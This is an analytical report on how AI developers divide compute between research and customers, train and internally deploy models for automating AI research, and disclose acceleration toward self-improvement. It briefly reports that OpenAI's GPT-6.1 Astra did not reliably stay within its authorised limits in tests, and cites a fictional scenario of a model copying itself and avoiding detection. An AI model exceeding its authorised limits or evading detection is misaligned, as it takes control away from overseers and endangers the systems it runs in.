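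| Extra chips bought per serving chip | Plan | Research chips, year 1 | All chips, year 2 | Research chips, year 2 | Research chips, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell less | 70 | 130 | 65 | 135 |
| 1 | Sell more | 50 | 150 | 75 | 125 |
| 3 | Sell less | 70 | 190 | 95 | 165 |
| 3 | Sell more | 50 | 250 | 125 | 175 |

With a low profit, selling more reduces the total amount of research. With a high profit, it increases the total, because the research lost this year is smaller than the research gained next year. If m is the number of extra chips that each serving chip pays for, and s is the share of next year's chips that goes to research, then selling more leads to more research in total when

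m × s > 1

In this example s is 0.5, so the plans are equal when m is 2.

The formula treats research next year as being as valuable as research today, but early discoveries can make later chips more useful. Suppose the 20 additional research chips in the first year lead to a method that makes every chip 10% more productive in the second. When m is 3, the company that sells less gets the equivalent of 104.5 research chips in the second year and 174.5 over both years, almost the same as the 175 it would get by selling more. If the method makes chips 20% more productive, selling less is clearly better.

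A company that expects to automate its research soon could value early research even more, since doing so a few months before a rival might give it a large lead in capability. But the same expectation can also be a reason to postpone some experiments, if next year's agents will get more out of each one.

The profit per chip depends on earlier research, because customers pay more for a better model and a more efficient model needs fewer chips to serve them. If a company stopped doing research, its profit per chip would probably fall as rivals released better models.

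Finally, money is only useful for research if there are chips to buy. In April 2026 the head of a cloud infrastructure company said that all the power available through the end of the year was already "spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of computing, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Higher prices reduce m, because the same profit buys fewer chips.

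### What is known about OpenAI's budget?

Epoch AI used press reports and its own estimates of training costs to break down OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024. OpenAI spent about $7 billion, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development and most of the rest to running models for users. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10% of the research budget paid for final training, and the rest went to basic research, experiments and artificial training data.

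OpenAI's research budget grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. But its total spending on computing grew faster. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts at roughly triple the 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which research would have received a little over half, down from about 70% in 2024. The $9 billion is a projection, so the real share may differ, but customers seem to have taken a growing share of a much larger budget.

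Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference to serve its users. That left about a third of its revenue for everything else, including staff. Many people also use ChatGPT without paying, so some of the computing power used for inference brought in no revenue.

OpenAI has not publicly filed its audited full-year results, but the journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

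OpenAI's profits from customers therefore didn't pay for its research in 2025; investors paid for much of it. OpenAI could add research chips without first earning the money, although investors presumably provided it because they expected customers to pay later.

OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its $50 billion for 2026. It has filed confidentially for a stock market listing but has pushed the listing to 2027, so there is no public prospectus.

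### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must release before selling shares to the public. It doesn't directly state how much computing power went to research and how much to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out limits on those amounts from the costs in the accounts.

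| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share for training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66%, while Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold. So customers did not crowd out research over that year. They probably helped pay for it, since Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

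This category is much broader than research on automating research. It includes training the models that Anthropic sells and running Claude for the company's own staff. Spending on a new version of Claude that customers like better would count as research spending even if that version did nothing to speed up Anthropic's research.

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude. That is about $10.8 billion for the half-year, or about $4.50 for each dollar of computing that served paying customers. If Anthropic had spent all of this on computing at the same price, m would have been about 4.5. If two thirds of the new chips had gone to research, m × s would have been about 3, well above the threshold of 1. Salaries and other costs would lower the result, but selling Claude still seems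 to have been a good way to fund later research.

Anthropic could also have sold more. It wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. At that rate, spending a tenth of its training, research and internal computing budget on serving customers instead would have brought in another $4 billion in six months.

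Anthropic has not officially explained why it didn't do this. It runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has not disclosed how it divides them, but several explanations fit the accounts. Additional customer use may be worth less than average, especially when it comes from subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee. Anthropic may also have needed the research to keep the customers it had. And it had plenty of money. By the end of September 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and had almost $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). More profit would not have bought it many more chips if suppliers had none to deliver.

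### The cost of chips at short notice

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November. The title of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, summarizes the change. The table combines these results with the earlier ones. The computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and Anthropic's statement that it earned $2.08 per dollar of computing in the second quarter.

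| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the return to a loss mainly to $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts. The price of this computing was much higher than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Short-term contracts therefore made up about half of its computing costs in the quarter. Anthropic expects to use even more computing under such contracts in the near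 term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

Anthropic could have avoided some of these purchases by moving chips from research to customers, or by turning more customers away. It paid the higher price instead, which suggests that it considered both uses very valuable. The profit on an additional customer was probably well below the average, because Anthropic had to either serve that customer with expensive chips or replace the chips it took from research.

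Researchers at METR, who reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing for experiments would significantly slow the company's progress within twelve months. They added that their view had changed during the review and that they might have missed some bottlenecks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the review was made public. Still, METR was in a good position to notice if serving customers left Anthropic's research seriously short of chips.

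AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a fictional scenario, describes one way a company might divide its computing power if it made automated research its priority. In 2027, the scenario's leading company uses about 35% for experiments, 20% for producing training data, 20% for training, 20% for outside customers, and only 5% to 10% for running its automated researchers. Anthropic's paying customers used at most 27% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026, which isn't far from the scenario's 20%. But Anthropic's share was that low partly because it earned so much from each chip, so the figure doesn't show that the company was following a similar plan.

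### When Anthropic ran short of chips

Companies have to buy computing power before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they pay for unused chips if they buy too much and lose customers to rivals if they buy too little. Anthropic bought too little in early 2026. According to AI Productivity, Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but that demand in the first quarter grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. That rate projects one quarter's growth over a full year, so Anthropic did not actually grow 80-fold.

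*Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that in late March, Anthropic lowered its limits on how much subscribers could use Claude on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. Customers also faced outages, and Tech Brew reported in April that frequent downtime was pushing some business clients to competitors.

The limits show that Anthropic was willing to annoy paying customers, and perhaps lose some, while most of its computing budget went to other uses. It may also have cut some research experiments, but it has not published the monthly figures that would show whether it did.

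Anthropic responded in May by renting all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Musk's company had built, with 220,000 Nvidia chips. It then doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its coding agent, on most paid plans and removed the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, according to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*. Its contracts with Musk's company have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware puts the full rate at about $3.1 billion a month.

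SpaceX rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with its own AI business, xAI. It could instead have used those chips to develop Grok and work toward the full automation that Musk expects at xAI by 2027. Renting them out might still make sense if xAI doesn't have enough good ideas to use all the chips, or if SpaceX will spend the rent on more chips later.

### OpenAI's "code red" and the researchers who left

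OpenAI's clearest turn towards its products came in early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In an internal memo reported by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, Altman told employees that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. He wanted it to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. To make room for this, he postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a personal morning briefing.

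Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote publicly that OpenAI was focusing on making ChatGPT more capable and more personal. The company released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks after the memo.

The code red is good evidence that a strong competitor can quickly change what OpenAI works on. It is weaker evidence that products took chips from research, because the projects Altman postponed were also products. One of them was advertising, so he gave up some short-term revenue to keep ChatGPT's users.

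Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 and wrote that he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. The Financial Times then reported, citing current and former employees, that other senior staff had left as OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing and investment.

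Both sides could be partly right. Epoch AI's estimates support Chen's claim that research, broadly defined, received more than half of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and 2025. But those research totals include the team training the next model for ChatGPT, so a researcher with an unusual idea could lose computing to that team without the total changing. People who leave may also have other reasons, and the Financial Times did not name most of its sources.

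Epoch AI thinks the market also influenced how OpenAI trained GPT-5. OpenAI used less computing power to train it than it had for GPT-4.5, an earlier model. Using more would have taken longer, and Epoch thinks OpenAI probably chose not to because of strong pressure from competitors. Including experiments, OpenAI's total spending on development probably still rose. So even if Epoch is right, the market changed how OpenAI did its research more than it changed the amount of research.

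In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-making app, and cited growing demand for computing power as one reason. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, so closing the app would have freed many chips. OpenAI may have used some for research, but it could also have used them for coding agents, which businesses pay for and its own researchers use.

### What Anthropic told investors about self-improvement

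In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In *When AI builds itself*, published four months earlier, the company had not called full self-improvement a goal. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic gave investors a stronger commercial reason to automate research than it had given the public. But he is summarising, and Anthropic may have meant the looser kind of self-improvement, in which people still direct the work.

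Anthropic also listed self-improvement as a risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an AI system that builds its successor could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could advance faster than safety.

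In the amended prospectus, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety rules. Rijo explains that meeting the definition could require additional safety measures. Anthropic based the statement on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

Companies have a legal reason to describe every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they omit. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common. A warning about self-improvement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects it soon. The word "imminently" is stronger evidence, because a company that only wanted to protect itself could have written that it might meet the definition at some point.

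### How could a share listing change the balance?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 and they opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

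Anthropic could spend the new money on chips for experiments without selling anything first. But the listing also gives it many more shareholders who want to see revenue. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) considers the share of computing power that earns revenue a key variable for Anthropic's profit margin, and expects this share to rise as demand for training stabilises. If Anthropic instead keeps increasing the share for research, because each new generation of agents makes research more rewarding, it will disappoint investors who accept this forecast.

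Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about half is due by the end of 2030. Many of the largest contracts require Anthropic to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

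Between October 2026 and the end of 2030, the commitments average about $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Its cash in September and the proceeds from the share sales total roughly $237 billion, enough to cover a little over two years of average payments if it had no other income or costs. Payments are only $69.8 billion in the first twelve months, so the financial pressure will increase later.

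If customers left, Anthropic would still have most of the chips and could use them for more research for a while, but it would soon need another source of money. It therefore has a strong reason to keep its customers even if it cares more about research than sales.

Shareholders have little formal power to change Anthropic's priorities. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and so has to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure" in deciding how fast to train and release its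 models.

These protections prevent investors from outvoting the founders, but they can't keep the share price up. If the price fell, Anthropic would raise less money from its next sale of shares, and its employees' shares would be worth less, which could make it easier for a rival to hire its researchers. Investors who want quick profits could therefore influence how Anthropic uses its chips without winning a vote. Investors who believe in automated research could encourage Anthropic to use more chips for research by paying more for the shares when it reports that its research has sped up.

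## Have developers trained their models for AI research before other work?

Developers have trained their models heavily on programming, which makes up a large part of AI research. But they have also trained the same models for law, finance and office work, so the evidence that they put coding first is stronger than the evidence that they put AI research first. Coding agents also earn a lot of money, so it is hard to tell why a company built one.

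### The prediction in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the leading AI company would build its models for AI research first. The forecast is written as a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its competitors. In late 2025, OpenBrain concentrates on models that can speed up AI research because it wants to beat both its American rivals and China. Its new model, Agent-1, is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". By early 2026, the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI.

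In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland give three reasons why Agent-1 is good at AI research: OpenBrain deliberately trains it for that, the company's own code is good training data, and a computer can easily check whether code works. The last two reasons would also apply to a company that only wanted to sell tools to programmers. A real model could therefore be better at AI research than at law even if its developer never decided to put research first.

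In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland (2026) found that AI was helping a lot with coding but not as much with other parts of AI research. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, whereas AI 2027 had put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. Lifland mainly graded what the models could do and didn't test whether any company had chosen to train its models for research at the expense of something else.

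### What OpenAI gave up for self-improvement

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus", but that it did not prioritise this because self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent.

Pachocki's statement is the most direct evidence that a developer has put AI research first, because he names a skill that OpenAI could have improved and chose not to. Mathematics would have been an attractive target because a computer can check many of the answers and a famous proof is good publicity.

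But mathematics research has few paying customers. A company that puts self-improvement ahead of mathematics might still put law or finance ahead of self-improvement, and Pachocki didn't compare self-improvement with either. He also praised OpenAI's "deep investment" in making ChatGPT better at giving health information, a skill that does little for AI research.

### The tests that developers built

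Developers have also worked hard to measure how well models do AI research. For OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) collected 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They chose contests that reflect the everyday skills of engineers at frontier developers. In each contest, an agent got a dataset, one GPU and 24 hours to train a model, and the researchers compared its predictions with those of the human contestants. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough to earn a medal in 16.9% of the contests. The agents could apply well-known methods but had trouble finding bugs and recovering from mistakes.

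*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's next test, was closer to research. Agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI spent several weeks on each paper, working with one of the paper's authors to write a list of pass-or-fail requirements, for a total of 8,316 across all the papers. On three of the papers, people with doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%.

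Those scores are long out of date, but OpenAI built both tests when its models were still poor at this work, so it evidently expected the skill to become important.

Having these tests doesn't mean OpenAI was training its models for AI research. Both papers describe the tests as a way to measure how autonomous a model is under the safety rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that feared automated research and wanted to avoid it would need the same tests.

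A developer can use an automatically graded test for reinforcement learning. OpenAI released PaperBench publicly and kept some additional papers for its own use, but it did not report training on either set.

MLE-bench and PaperBench both give the agent a goal, but Anthropic has tested something closer to choosing a research direction. Anthropic says it found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

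The researchers had done badly at all of these moments, so their decisions were easy to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Still, the test shows that Anthropic is trying to measure research judgement, which is less obviously valuable to outside customers than working code.

### How AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training

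Google has gone beyond testing and used AI to make its own models cheaper to train. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that searches for better algorithms in a repeating loop:

1. The system takes promising programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Two Gemini models suggest changes. The faster model produces many ideas, and the more capable one produces fewer, better ones.
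3. Automatic tests run the new programs and score them.
4. The programs and their scores go into the database, and the system uses the best ones for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to make one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have originally taken up only about 5% of the training time.

The gain is small, but it was measured in the training of the same family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise this kind of calculation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres too, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

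AlphaEvolve provides less evidence about how Google trains its models. It ran on the ordinary Gemini Flash and Pro models, so Google didn't need a model specially trained for AI research. The main requirement was a task that a computer could score.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on problems outside AI research. It tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and in 20% of cases the system improved on the best known solution. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, and that it had also reduced errors in DNA sequencing by 30% and helped a delivery company plan shorter routes.

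Google used AlphaEvolve internally before selling it. By May 2025, AlphaEvolve's method for assigning jobs had been in use for over a year. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced the first limited access for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made the tool generally available in July 2026. Google therefore benefited from AlphaEvolve's discoveries for more than a year and a half before any cloud customer could use the tool. The delay may have been deliberate, but turning a research system into a product also takes time.

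### Training for bankers, lawyers and nurses

OpenAI built a much broader test in September 2025, called GDPval after gross domestic product. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, financial analysts, estate agents and software developers, but not AI researchers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

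OpenAI used GDPval to sell its models, not just to track the effect of AI on jobs. When it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it advertised the model's GDPval score and its results on an internal test of the spreadsheet work that junior investment bankers do.

OpenAI was also paying for training material in finance. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the company had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, some from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to help teach its AI the work of a junior banker. They earned $150 an hour on the project, called Mercury, for writing instructions and building financial models of deals such as stock market listings.

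The project shows that OpenAI trained its models for other jobs before it had finished an automated researcher. The labor was also cheap. Paying 100 people $150 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would cost $30 million, or about 0.3% of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2025. Training a model on their work would add to that cost, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

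Anthropic has also released products for work outside AI research. It launched a version of Claude for financial companies in July 2025 and added tools for legal work, such as reviewing contracts, in early 2026.

None of this contradicts *AI 2027* outright, since in that scenario Agent-1 is good at many things and OpenBrain later pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. A training run can include exercises from many fields, so a company can favour one without excluding the rest. The shares of computing power and staff time given to each field would show a company's priorities, but no frontier developer has published them.

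### Coding agents earn money and do research

Coding probably gets a large share of the training, but coding agents are useful for both AI research and other work. OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code all automate software engineering, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) calls a key component of AI R&D. Programmers at other companies pay for the same products.

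Claude Code started as an internal tool. Boris Cherny, an engineer who joined Anthropic in September 2024, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that he built the first version as an experiment. Anthropic's staff received a version in November, and half of the company's engineers were using it within five days. Cherny said Anthropic then debated whether to release the tool, because it might be worth more as a secret advantage.

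In 2026, Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a similar account of the tool's origin. He said he had encouraged staff to use models to speed up their own research, and that he suggested selling the tool after seeing how quickly it spread inside the company.

Anthropic used Claude Code for its own work first, but only for a few months. It released a preview in February 2025, and by September customers were paying for it at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to an announcement that Lifland quotes. Anthropic writes that before the preview, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its main codebase. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%. Nearly all of the growth in Claude's share therefore came after outsiders, including competitors, could use Claude Code.

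The debate Cherny describes is good evidence that Anthropic thought the tool gave it a research advantage. Its decision to release the tool suggests it expected to gain more from doing so than from keeping it internal. Customers' payments help fund chips, and their use of the tool shows Anthropic where its models fail.

A good coding agent also makes it faster to build products for other professions. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which does office tasks such as organising files and preparing documents. Its developers said they had built it in about a week and a half, mostly with Claude Code. So a company that only wanted to sell software to lawyers and accountants might still start with coding.

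Some skills are useful almost only to AI developers. OpenAI's self-improvement tests include finding the cause of its own failed experiments and writing fast programs for its own chip. If OpenAI trained its models extensively on tasks like these, that training would be hard to explain as an attempt to please customers. The tests are part of OpenAI's safety rules, though, so they don't prove that it trained its models this way.

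### Why do developers use models before releasing them?

How a company uses its best model could reveal more about its priorities than what it trains the model to do. In internal deployment, a company uses a model in its own work before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This speeds up the company's research without helping rivals.

*AI 2027* predicts that this will become deliberate. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-2, which it keeps training and updates every day. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The company decides not to release it yet because it wants to concentrate on its own research, though its official reason is that the model is dangerous and might be able to copy itself to other computers and avoid detection.

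The two reasons are hard to separate from outside because a model that is very good at AI research is both risky to release and valuable to keep. Some delay is also normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that companies often take a few months to release a model after the first internal results, partly because they test it for dangerous behaviour.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the company asked 130 of its researchers how much more work they could do with it. Anthropic announced the model in April but released it only to a limited group of organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model.

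Two facts support this explanation. Mythos Preview was finding serious vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them, and the partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that mainly wanted to keep a research advantage would be unlikely to give the model to Google, even for security work.

Anthropic still gained an advantage, because its own researchers could use Mythos Preview for anything and most of their competitors could not. The restriction may also have suited Anthropic because it was short of chips. It was already limiting existing subscribers' use that spring, and it would have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. These benefits don't show that the safety reason was false, but they made it easier for the company to be cautious.

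#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, for a safety reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is probably not a pretext for reserving the model for OpenAI's own research, because an agent that exceeds its authority is also dangerous inside the company's systems.

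OpenAI planned to keep using the base model, which is the model after pre-training but before post-training. This can make sense if the problem came from post-training, because the developer can give up the finished product and post-train the same base model again with different exercises. It doesn't have to repeat the pre-training, which takes a lot of computing power. But a new version might have the same fault if the cause was already in the base model.

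#### Anthropic's unreleased models

The purpose of three other Anthropic models is much less clear. METR, which reviewed the company's research in 2026, calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, and its staff used them to help develop further models, according to The Indian Express (2026).

The article gives no reason why Anthropic had not released the models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, did explain why the company had removed so much from METR's public report. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. But he was talking about the report, not about the decision to keep the models inside the company.

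When METR published its report on 5 November, Model 4 had been finished for about two months at most, so ordinary testing could explain why customers did not have it. Model 2 had been finished for at least three months, which is also within the normal range before a release. Anthropic may have kept the models to itself for safety or competitive advantage, because they were too expensive to sell, or because it meant them only as steps towards a later product. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, when AI could do very little research by itself, so companies have reasons other than automating research for not releasing a model.

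#### When a company admits to both motives

A sincere safety reason for withholding something doesn't rule out a commercial one, and a company can state both. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good, which would have made it less useful for detecting bad behaviour. A secondary purpose was to stop rivals from using the reasoning for distillation. In this case, OpenAI withheld part of the model's output, not the model itself.

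In November 2026, OpenAI sold its best research model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to outside developers, even though it had rated the model High for self-improvement. OpenAI's staff had the model first, but competitors could also use it to speed up their own research. If OpenAI had cared only about its research lead, it would have had a good reason to wait longer before selling it.

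## How far do the evidence and the companies' motives support their claims?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. But the true figure could be much lower or higher, and Anthropic has kept most of the supporting evidence private. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

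The companies' motives don't show how far to believe their claims, because the companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down their progress in automating research.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The most obvious reason is money, because a company that expects its models to improve themselves can promise investors profits far beyond what its current sales would justify. Anthropic made a pitch like this in 2023. When METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, Anthropic was two weeks away from a stock market listing that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

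Claims of rapid progress also help companies recruit. Researchers may want to work where they expect the next big advance, and employees who own shares gain if the company succeeds.

Finally, a company that seems close to building self-improving AI can tell its government that the country must not let the company fall behind. That argument could help it get electricity for its data centres, protection against distillation by foreign rivals, or a say in writing the rules.

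### Reasons to play it down

The same claim could persuade a government to regulate the company more strictly. It could also help competitors, who learn something just from hearing that a method works.

A company's safety rules can also give it a reason to prefer a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. These measures cost money and may slow research, so Anthropic would benefit from an estimate just below the threshold.

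In October 2026, Google had motives both to play down acceleration and to play it up. It wrote in its safety report that it had found no significant acceleration, which made Argon easier to release. Later that month, Pichai forecast that acceleration would continue, which was good news for investors. Both statements could be true, but someone who read only one of them would get a misleading picture.

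### What did Anthropic say in public and in private?

Anthropic's statements are easier to check because METR read a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of 2.

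METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference is tiny, but it determines which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

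Anthropic's estimates then rose over the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

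On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

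It is hard to say which motive was at work. In August, Anthropic gave the public the less alarming version, which fits a wish to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold. It made the stronger claim nine days before its shares began trading, when investors were paying close attention. But METR's report had come out in between, after which a claim of "less than two" would have been hard to maintain. Anthropic's new estimates may also reflect new models.

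McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said on 5 November that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its progress. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat.

### How METR studied Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would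 not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team didn't fully agree.

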